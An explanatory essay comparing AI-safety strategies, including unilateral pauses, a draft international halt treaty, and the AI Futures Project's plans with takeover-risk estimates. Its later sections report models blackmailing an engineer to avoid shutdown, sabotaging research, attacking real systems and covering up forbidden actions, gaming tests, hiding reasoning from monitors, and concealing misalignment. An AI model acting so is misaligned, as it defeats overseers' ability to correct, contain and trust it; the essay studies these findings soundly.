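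He calls the view he opposes SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". On this view, a careful company should stop even if its competitors won't, its employees should resign even if they work on alignment, and a careful country should restrict AI even if others keep racing. If all of them did so and the race continued, only people who had never worried much about the risks would be left at the frontier.

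In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen, so Plan C may account for a large share of the futures that go well. But he doesn't accept that calls to stop do the damage Alexander fears. Plan C would suffer if every careful person left the industry, but a few more resignations or a somewhat louder campaign could help both plans. People who understand the danger well enough to demand a halt might also demand that a leader use its lead to slow down.

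I think both can be right, because they are discussing different quantities of the same thing.

 Alexander's warning applies to a mass departure of careful people, and Mowshowitz's reply to the smaller number likely to leave in practice.

### An outsider's reading of Anthropic

No company has announced that it is following Plan C. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tries to infer Anthropic's plan from its conduct. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and use up its lead on alignment research, before finishing the intelligence explosion and gambling on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI.

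CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but first gives six points in its favour:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few plans that anyone has laid out in full.
- The strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible.
- People today are not very moral, which might be a reason for Anthropic to gather power.
- Anthropic's models show less everyday misalignment than OpenAI's.
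- Commercial success brings influence over policy.
- Anthropic has probably made some of its competitors safer.

Only the first point directly supports using the lead to slow down, because there would be little reason to stop near the threshold if the risk of misalignment were negligible. Influence over policy and competitors would be worth having even if Anthropic never stopped, so it is a reason to want a careful company to prosper. The good behaviour of present models is encouraging, but the plan concerns much more capable ones. CA23's first objection is that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use.

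Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes the strategy differently, as a "Race to the Top." He says this means that Anthropic adopts good practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers, not that it rushes to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits join because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission.

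The two accounts are hard to tell apart from outside, because both explain why Anthropic wants to be ahead and a company following either would look much the same until it reached the threshold. Amodei describes neither a pivotal act nor a point at which Anthropic would use up its whole lead. He also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which gives Anthropic a reason to keep going even if every American competitor became as careful as he would like. CA23's version is best treated as an informed guess about what the company would do under pressure.

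### When the government runs the race

A country can follow the same strategy. In "The Project", Aschenbrenner expected the American government to take charge of AGI without necessarily nationalising the companies. He compared the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The leading researchers would move to a secure site, and the companies would supply the models and data centres under government direction. He thought only a state could keep Chinese spies out, and that superintelligence would be too important militarily to leave to a start-up's chief executive.

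*Situational Awareness* also argues that the United States could use part of its lead to get safety right during the intelligence explosion, and that a lead of a year or two would be far safer than one of a month or two. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race. The paper argues that China would accept because it would have no better option.

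A government can widen the gap in ways a company can't. It can merge the country's AI labs, so that they stop using up their lead racing each other, and it can obstruct competitors abroad. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan B, the United States would do both, combining its companies' efforts and sabotaging China's. Each month of delay would allow another month of safety research, provided China doesn't retaliate. Lifland would negotiate first and keep Plan B in reserve, while Aschenbrenner would win the lead first and then negotiate from it. Aschenbrenner's order gives the United States more bargaining power, but China would have to watch the Americans extend their lead for years, with only a promise that they would be generous later.

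A single state project also removes one of Plan C's weak points, because it doesn't need other American companies to join its pause, though it still has a foreign competitor.

### If everyone who thinks themselves good did the same

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has long admired Alexander and objects to Plan C on what he takes to be Alexander's own principles. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) compares the proposal to a belligerent post by an American technology entrepreneur. Despite their very different tones, he thinks both plans make the same argument, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we must build it before the bad guys do.

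Buterin's test is a version of the Golden Rule: act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He finds it in a 2010s essay by Alexander, which recommends "asymmetric" weapons. Logical argument is asymmetric because it works better for people who are right, while violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. A secret race is also symmetric, because it favours whoever has the most chips and the best researchers, and careful people have no advantage in getting either. He adds that in most conflicts, both sides may have good reason to think they are right.

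The objection is practical as well as moral. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a Chinese company each decide that they are the careful one. Each accelerates to widen its lead, and their efforts largely cancel out. They all reach the threshold sooner and close together, so none of them has much time to slow down before the others catch up. The plan can only work for a group if the others don't copy it, and the group can't stop them from doing so unless it stays so far ahead that copying doesn't matter.

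In a reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander agrees that win-win bargains are better. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. If both fail, the remaining option is to keep racing, and he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert because war is evil, or ask one nuclear power to disarm while its enemies kept their weapons.

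This answers the charge that Alexander prefers a race. It is a weaker answer to Buterin's practical point, because the companies would still have to agree on who belongs in the careful group, and each would still be racing while it waited to see whether the others would pause. Alexander concedes that the careful companies might fail to agree.

In one of Pace's own analogies, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that broke up the cartels' plot would surely arrest the citizens too. Unlike Alexander's examples, Pace's reflect that the supposed defenders are building the very thing that threatens everyone. A Ukrainian army doesn't endanger the world as a misaligned superintelligence would, whoever built it.

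But Pace has also changed who is choosing. His Mexican government can stop both groups, while Alexander's soldier can only lay down his own gun. A government that can halt all the developers doesn't need Plan C and has little excuse for choosing it. An employee of one company has no such power, so Alexander's comparison fits them better, at least if their work makes the careful company more likely to win and to stop. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI (posting as So8res, 2026), says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build the technology because one can do so more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

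### What would make a leader stop

The strategy depends on whether the leader will stop when it has the most to lose by stopping. Its newest model will be the most valuable product in the world, its competitors will be close, and it won't know for certain that the model is dangerous. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. That condition is hard to meet, because a worrying test result seldom proves that safety is impossible, and there will usually be a plausible fix to try while the work continues.

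Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, raises a related difficulty about companies that promise to pause if others do. To keep that promise, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they will respond, and he observes that companies tend not to do this. A company that uses its lead to slow down would also have to guess how far behind its competitors are, and it would be uncertain about its own model as well. It would lose the race if it overestimated its lead and go back to work too early if it underestimated it.

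The companies' past behaviour gives some reason to doubt that they would slow down at the end. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) points out that the heads of the leading companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction in 2023 and then sped up. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and stronger models continued to appear. After this criticism was published, Anthropic delayed a training run in November, and the delay is real evidence that the company will make some sacrifice. But a delay of about six weeks at a convenient time is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead just before superintelligence.

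A leader could make stopping more likely by deciding in advance what would trigger it and giving someone else a say. It could publish the test results that would end capability work, or sign an agreement with its nearest careful competitor so that neither loses to the other by pausing. Employees could refuse to continue, and the anonymous complaints at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that some already want to. Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. They may see the warning signs as early as the company does, but the company will still decide whether to stop unless a law gives them or a regulator that power.

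## The case for a halt in which nobody continues, or many continue in the open

Some people support a halt but don't want governments to exempt a single project from it. They object that the project would still be building the dangerous technology, possibly before anyone knew how to make it safe, and that nobody outside could match the power of the people in charge. Some of these critics want every developer to stop, for decades if necessary. Others would let many developers continue slowly and in public, under limits that governments raise together.

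### A draft agreement to stop everyone

MIRI's governance team has written a detailed plan for a halt without exceptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and nearly all other countries would eventually join. The halt has to be global because, if only the two leading countries stopped, the team expects that the next-closest developer would reach the present frontier in perhaps a couple of years.

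The draft agreement would let anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval and inspectors would monitor the work. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times that limit. The MAGIC plan has the same upper limit but exempts its own consortium. Under the draft agreement, people could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems, such as those that drive cars. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

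The agreement would also ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. This is a much less familiar kind of restriction. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so officials could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Developers doing medium-sized training runs would have to use methods from an approved list. If inspectors found a new method, they would have reason to suspect forbidden research.

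The team dislikes restricting research but thinks a cap on computing power would soon fail without such restrictions. By the estimate they use, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without asking permission. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind present language models, saved about as much computation by itself as two years of average progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that nobody would notice the work.

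Countries would accept these measures gradually, beginning with transparency and confidence-building and adding stricter ones as political support grew. Arms control has usually developed this way.

The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might end once alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Ending it would also require strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. The halt could therefore end in something quite like the single project, but only after the researchers had agreed that it was likely to succeed. Their agreement would be hard to get because nobody could test the methods on a superintelligence before building one.

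The team admits that a halt would have substantial drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and investors would lose money. Inspectors might learn secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. The team thinks these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid a risk of extinction that many experts put at around 10%.

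Despite this plan's long horizon, it matters when the halt begins. A ban on training is enough only while existing models are safe to run. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or that can do much of the work of improving AI, governments must also control how people use it, which requires more intrusive inspection. In 2025 the team hoped to stop before that point, but AI already does a good deal of AI research. If governments stopped only large training runs today, companies would keep their automated researchers and could use them to look for better methods. A halt that began in 2027 would probably need rules on the use of existing models, which the draft avoids.

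### The shutdown branch of *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to an indefinite halt, which its own scenario considers as Plan S. *Executive summary*, a blog post condensing the scenario, quotes the group's reasoning at length. The group thinks the best versions of Plan S have two steps. Developers first stop making frontier models more capable, because nobody knows how far or how fast the present course will take them. After several years of thought, the world resumes with a plan for going forward safely.

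The group expects even a well-run Plan S to "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race, so it doesn't recommend the plan. It says the choice depends partly on how long a deal between the United States and China would last and whether more capable AI would help with safety early in the deal. Plan S is the better choice for someone who expects a durable deal and little help from stronger models. The group cites as a warning the START nuclear treaties, which fell apart after about thirty years. But thirty years is a very long time for alignment research, and most supporters of a halt would be very happy with one that lasted that long.

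Nate Soares of MIRI takes the other side. In comments collected in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he calls the AI Futures Project's Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. He thinks its main value might be producing evidence so alarming that world leaders switch to Plan S, which he believes has a chance.

Nobody has tested an indefinite halt on paper as thoroughly as *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) tests its own proposal. Thomas Larsen, its first author, would like to see competing plans written out in the same depth. *Plan A* points out that proposals that stay abstract can hide contradictions. This applies to Plan S too, because its supporters have described the start of the halt far more fully than what people would do in its fifteenth year.

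### Slow progress by many developers

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but would have arrived in 2030 if governments had done nothing. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. Each declares its computing infrastructure, and together they take control of the supply of new chips.

All developers then stop training new models while the two governments negotiate the longer arrangement. Companies continue to serve customers, but monitors check that their chips run only existing models. Plan A and Plan S both begin with a general halt, and the two would be hard to tell apart for the first year or so.

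Training resumes in the early 2030s under what the group calls total research transparency. Companies have to publish their methods and let others use their models. The weights stay secret because a covert project could use them to start its own intelligence explosion, and terrorists could strip out the safeguards. The two governments gradually raise the shared capability ceiling and steer companies towards larger training runs rather than new methods, since inspectors can count chips but can't stop an idea from spreading.

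Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that he wants the technology to spread before it advances further. AI companies are now automating their own jobs before most others, and he thinks the world would be much better off if they automated their own last. People would then have years of experience with capable AI in ordinary work before it started to improve itself quickly.

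Larger training runs need more chips, and if the deal collapsed, those chips would speed up any race that followed. The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal ended, each country would destroy its machines to keep them from the other. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a delay of even days could be fatal, because a country planning to break the deal might have troops ready to defend its data centres. One critic in Mowshowitz's collection couldn't imagine Canadian voters allowing the construction.

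In the mid-2030s the governments pause again, when AI matches top human experts in every field but is cheaper and much faster. At the scenario's default pace, according to *Executive summary*, such systems are only two months away from superintelligence. The governments stop here because they expect to be able to contain these systems even if some are hostile.

Astral Codex Ten describes the systems working in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people, while expert teams keep trying to break the security. Researchers build some deliberately misaligned models, under extreme precautions, to find out what they do.

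Billions of copies then work on alignment. They first help produce AI systems honest enough to do research without sabotaging it, and these more trustworthy systems take over the work. At best, they would replace present methods with a more mathematical kind of AI that lets researchers prove things about its behaviour.

Ordinary life would still change faster than it ever has, though more slowly than in an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans do paid work, with a citizens' dividend to support everyone else.

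Around 2040, if people have become very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The AI systems then begin to build superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten says this last step comes so soon mainly for the sake of the story, and that the systems could take until 2100 if they needed to. The second pause could also continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment.

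The hurry before 2040 has several causes. The deal might lapse, and someone might make progress on hidden chips. Better methods might let a university train a dangerous model on its own machines. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war would also remain possible while the world waited for AI that might help prevent them. These risks are reasons to think in decades rather than centuries, and they apply to Plan S as well.

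Dividing the work among dozens of companies prevents any of them from gaining a decisive lead, but it creates more chances for a mistake. A single project has one board that must judge each safety case correctly. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, regulators in several countries would have to judge safety cases from many companies, some of which would look for the most lenient regulator. The group worries most that a dangerous design will get through all the safeguards.

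### Whether alignment research needs more capable models

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project both think alignment research will go much better with very capable AI, so they expect each year of a freeze at today's level to achieve little.

One reason is that researchers need something to study. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was very worried about future ones. If the worst failures appear only in future models, researchers working during a freeze would have few examples of them.

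This argument is weaker now than when Hubinger made it. A year later, his colleague Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they knew were forbidden. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models and now spends much of its time investigating such incidents. Researchers limited to the models of December 2026 would have plenty of failures to investigate.

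The other reason is the research labour AIs could supply. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't solve the problem. But he finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each as good as a human and thinking a hundred times faster, could solve it in a few years, provided they are actually aligned and not deceiving anyone.

Scher and colleagues doubt that the condition can be met in time. The first AI systems to match human researchers may not be able to solve alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but alignment needs to be solved before they are built. Developers would have to either align the early systems or get useful work out of misaligned ones, and Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely to succeed. Soares expects that people and AI systems working together would settle on wrong answers. He thinks an honest AI working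 as a researcher would probably tell its developers to abandon modern methods altogether, and that they would probably carry on regardless.

The AI Futures Project is right only if, at some level of ability, AI can do the hard research while people can still contain it and check its work. Containing it is easier than checking its work. Guards and slow cables might keep a hostile system inside a building, but they wouldn't stop it from proposing a subtly wrong theory of alignment, which people would eventually have to act on. Kokotajlo himself worries that an intelligent system could realise it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to.

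When an AI system proves a theorem in a formal language, a simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the system. Alignment researchers have no comparable formal statement of what they want to prove, so AI's recent successes in mathematics don't settle whether to use powerful but untrusted AI for alignment research. If researchers could find such a statement, perhaps with help from current models, the case for doing so would become much stronger.

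Those present models also weaken Kokotajlo's comparison with research by humans alone, because they would still be available during a freeze and can already do some alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. It worked on one at a time and, without human help, searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained other models. For all ten, it found changes that improved the models' scores on the relevant tests without making them less capable.

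This is impressive, but Claude could measure its progress because the tests already existed. A better score might also mean only that the model has learned to pass one kind of test, a problem Anthropic had already seen in its own training.

### Evidence from Claude

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. Some, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause and tested remedies in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).

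They concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap because nearly all of it consisted of conversations, while the dilemmas required Claude to act on its own with software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model relied on what it had learned from the internet about how AI behaves, including science fiction. In one of the tests, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

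The researchers then gave older Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4, various kinds of extra training and measured how often the models misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
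| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice conversations worked best for their size, even though they looked least like the test, since the AI in them never had to resist temptation itself. The model trained on them also did better than the others on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on near-copies of the test brought little improvement elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider near-copies risky because they suppress the bad behaviour without fixing its cause. Anthropic had used near-copies to train Sonnet 4.5, which almost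 never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in very different situations more often than later models did.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AI. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. A companion study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), showed that two models with identical final alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of their intended behaviour.

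These results count against the claim that a freeze would produce little safety progress. Kutasov and colleagues learned useful things from models that were no longer Anthropic's best, and Anthropic has used the methods to improve later ones. The work also took little compute. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training a model with a trillion weights on 3 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, around a five-hundredth of the draft agreement's threshold for requiring approval. A cap on large training runs wouldn't prevent such experiments, as long as regulators let researchers adjust existing models. A ban on research might prevent them, because a method that gives a model better judgement can also make it a better product.

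But the study also partly supports the other side. Training on conversations had been good enough while people mostly talked to Claude, and the gap became clear only when Claude could act by itself. If developers had stopped in 2023, researchers would have had much less chance of finding it. Later models may have gaps of their own. The experiments tested behaviour in a few fictional dilemmas, and a more capable model might recognise such a test and behave well until it ended.

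Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which some training carried over to new situations and some didn't. Anthropic's researchers have found methods that can work, but they can't yet rely on them. A developer should therefore be slow to conclude from one model's good behaviour that the next will be safe. That is a reason to wait before building the next one, though waiting may not produce a reliable method.

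Lindsey's update also bears on the AI Futures Project's hopes for containment. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Astral Codex Ten expects developers to keep the reasoning readable once they no longer have to race. Developers could certainly avoid training methods that make it less readable. But if models need to write down less as they become more capable, they would become harder to supervise each time governments raised the ceiling, even if governments raised it slowly.

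During a freeze, researchers could use existing models to study why training carries over from conversations to independent work, or from one kind of dilemma to another. But they couldn't find out whether it carries over from a model they can supervise to one they can't, because they would have to build the second model. The first few years would probably be the most productive, while known failures remained unexplained and researchers had promising methods to compare. After that, the argument for building a slightly more capable model under close supervision would become stronger. Because both the draft agreement and the two-step version of Plan S allow this, much of their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is over how many years to wait first.

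## How much time each strategy buys, and estimates of the remaining risk

The size of a company's lead limits how long it can slow down for safety without being overtaken, and the leading American companies are now very close together. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the front-runner to be three to nine months ahead of its nearest rival. When they later checked the forecast against events, the actual gap was zero to two months, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the AI Futures Project's newer scenario.

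Release dates are a less reliable guide to which company is ahead. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's review of its forecast thought customers were getting the best coding models about a month after the companies did, which would leave a company little time to pull ahead in secret. The delay has probably grown since then, because Anthropic and OpenAI now reportedly keep much stronger models private. Two companies that look equally advanced from outside could therefore be months apart, and neither would know for certain which was ahead.

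The American lead over China is somewhat longer. Amodei says it is rarely more than six to twelve months, and Lifland thinks it is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he believes safety requires.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images and public sources that the campus has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

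Comparing single sites could mislead, since China might spread its chips across many smaller sites. But China also makes far fewer chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce about 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia. Export controls limit Huawei's ability to catch up.

One of Huawei's main problems is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data fast enough to keep it working. Epoch AI, the research group that published both estimates, expects the shortage to ease by 2028 as Chinese factories make more memory. But by then, Nvidia's chips should do nine times as much computing as Huawei's for each gigabyte of memory, up from nearly three times in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about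 11% of Nvidia's.

The American government could give away much of this advantage by allowing chip exports to China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, if China bought three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, its own chipmakers couldn't match that much computing power before 2028, and perhaps not before 2029.

It is hard to estimate how many months of lead an advantage in chips provides. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a developer with 7% of the leader's computing power would need almost two and a half years to match the leader's present model through better methods alone. Chinese developers seem to be much closer than that. They may be making up for their lack of chips by copying American methods and training on American models' answers, and American companies may not be using all their computing power for any one model.

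Chips could matter more once AI systems do most of the research. A developer with 14 times as many chips as a rival could run roughly 14 times as many artificial researchers and test more of their ideas, so the American lead over China might grow just when someone wanted to use it. Two American companies with similar numbers of chips would not gain this advantage over each other.

### One month, six months and three years

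Suppose a company stops improving its model when it is six months, or 26 weeks, ahead of its rivals. The rivals close a third of that gap through leaks and imitation, which leaves the company about 17 weeks. It needs the last four to release its finished system, so it has 13 weeks for safety work. Testing takes five weeks, and repairing what the tests find takes the other eight. The company can repair its model once but has no time to test whether the repair worked.

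These durations are invented, but they show how quickly a developer can use up a sizable lead. Under the same assumptions, a one-month lead is too short even for the release, while a three-year lead leaves time for seven rounds of testing and repair and a final test.

| Lead at the start | Left after rivals gain a third | Left after setting aside four weeks for release | Full rounds of testing and repair |
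|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 weeks | None | 0 |
| 6 months | 17 weeks | 13 weeks | 1, with no test of the repair |
| 3 years | 104 weeks | 100 weeks | 7, with a final test |

A company with a one-month lead would have to choose between releasing a model it had barely tested and letting someone else go first. Several rounds of testing and repair matter because the first repair may only teach the model to pass the first test. Researchers need time to notice this, work out why it happened and try something else.

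The result for the company with the six-month lead depends heavily on the assumptions. If rivals gained half of the lead instead of a third, the company couldn't complete even one round. If AI systems helped it test, repair and release in half the time, it could complete two rounds and would at least find out whether its first repair had worked. The company with the one-month lead still couldn't finish its first tests.

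Rivals might speed up too. In the race the AI Futures Project calls Plan D, AI software research runs at 5 times its present speed in early 2030 and 25 times by the middle of the year. At 25 times the present speed, a follower would cover six months of today's progress in about a week. A company that measured its lead at today's pace would badly overestimate how long rivals would take to catch up.

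A halt changes this calculation, because the only remaining followers are covert projects with fewer chips and people. In the AI Futures Project's Plan S, as Hamamoto describes it, AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. A rival moving at a tenth of the old speed would take five years to close a six-month gap. So if the halt holds, a single project could get its three years without being three years ahead when the halt begins.

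### Why a six-week delay may buy only two or three days

A stop buys much less time if it applies to only one part of the work. Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low.

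Starting one training run six weeks late delays dangerous AI by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can still test ideas on small models, improve their methods and refine existing models, and the large run can use what they learn. The company has to wait longer for the new model's help with research, but it loses little of its other progress towards later models.

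A waiting period affects the research more directly. It would bar a company from using a new model to improve the next one until some time had passed. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. If it kept this up throughout the period of very rapid progress, Lifland would expect the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Fourteen days can achieve more than six weeks because the wait repeats with each new model.

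Amodei wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A legal waiting period could thus provide about as much time as the observed gap between the leading companies, without requiring any of them to stop.

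Governments could also limit the computing power that companies use for research. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research and development. He suggested reducing this to about 10%, which would leave more for customers and safety research. A company that uses its lead to pause would have to limit its own research in a similar way. If it stopped its largest training run but kept looking for better methods, it would still move closer to the threshold, even if it believed it had stopped.

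### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt estimated in 2025 how much time different levels of political will might provide, and how much risk would remain. In his Plan A, strong international cooperation would allow ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled transition to more capable AI. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only two to nine months.

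His Plans D and E rank below these. Plan D leaves safety to a small team inside a company. Plan E describes a situation in which hardly anyone makes a serious effort and the most useful thing to do is build political will. He put the risk that AI systems would seize control at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the others in between.

His estimate for Plan C looks optimistic, because the lead between companies has since been zero to two months, which barely reaches the bottom of his range. The top of the range is realistic only if the American companies use their joint lead over China, as in Alexander's version of the strategy. If one American company close behind the others refused to take part, the others could use only their lead over that company.

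Greenblatt estimated that risk would be much lower under Plan A, but he concluded that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies were crucial to both. These views are consistent because someone deciding where to work has to consider how likely a plan is and how much they could do to bring it about, as well as how safe it would be.

### Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040*

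Hamamoto reproduces a more detailed comparison that Lifland made for *AI 2040*. The plan letters here are the AI Futures Project's. The transition in the table runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that can take over the world. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with aims of their own seize control. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the six authors, including Greenblatt, and the other figures are Lifland's own.

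| *AI 2040* plan | Length of transition | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown, with public research | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the extra lead for safety | About 3 years with physical attacks, or 2 without | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
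| C: the leading company burns some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland also compared how much safety work developers could do under Plans A and D. Plan A would provide a million researcher-years, against 200 under Plan D, and 100 billion H100-equivalent-years of computing power for safety, against 500,000. An H100-equivalent-year is the work that one H100 chip could do in a year. The slower transition under Plan A would thus give safety researchers 5,000 times as much labour and 200,000 times as much computing power, yet Lifland still sees a 28% chance that AI takes over. He evidently thinks that some of the problems might remain unsolved even after that much work.

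Time doesn't explain all of the differences between the plans. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D, but Lifland gives it a 15-point better chance of avoiding a takeover. In Plan C, the leading company sets aside at least a month for safety at the most important moment, while in Plan D developers may devote as little as 1% of their resources to it. Plan A lasts about three years longer than the slower version of Plan B and gains 22 points. These estimates suggest that a leader who takes safety seriously for a few weeks reduces the risk considerably, though less than several years of cooperation would.

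Avoiding an AI takeover wouldn't be enough for a good outcome. If AI doesn't seize control, Lifland puts the chance of a great future at a little under 60% under Plan A and 40% under Plan D. Some of the other outcomes could involve wars or dictatorships, since the AI Futures Project raises both in its objections to Plan D.

The table has no row for a halt with a single government-led project. Plan A is the closest in length, but in giving it 72%, Lifland assumes that rival companies and outside auditors can see how developers train their models. A secret project might have as much time and still miss mistakes that outsiders would catch. It would also concentrate power more than Plan A, so a great future might be less likely even if the project's managers kept control of the AI.

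The table also omits the AI Futures Project's Plan S, in which nobody continues frontier AI development. The group doubts that such a halt would last but thinks it might still be better than Plan A, so 72% may not be the highest chance available.

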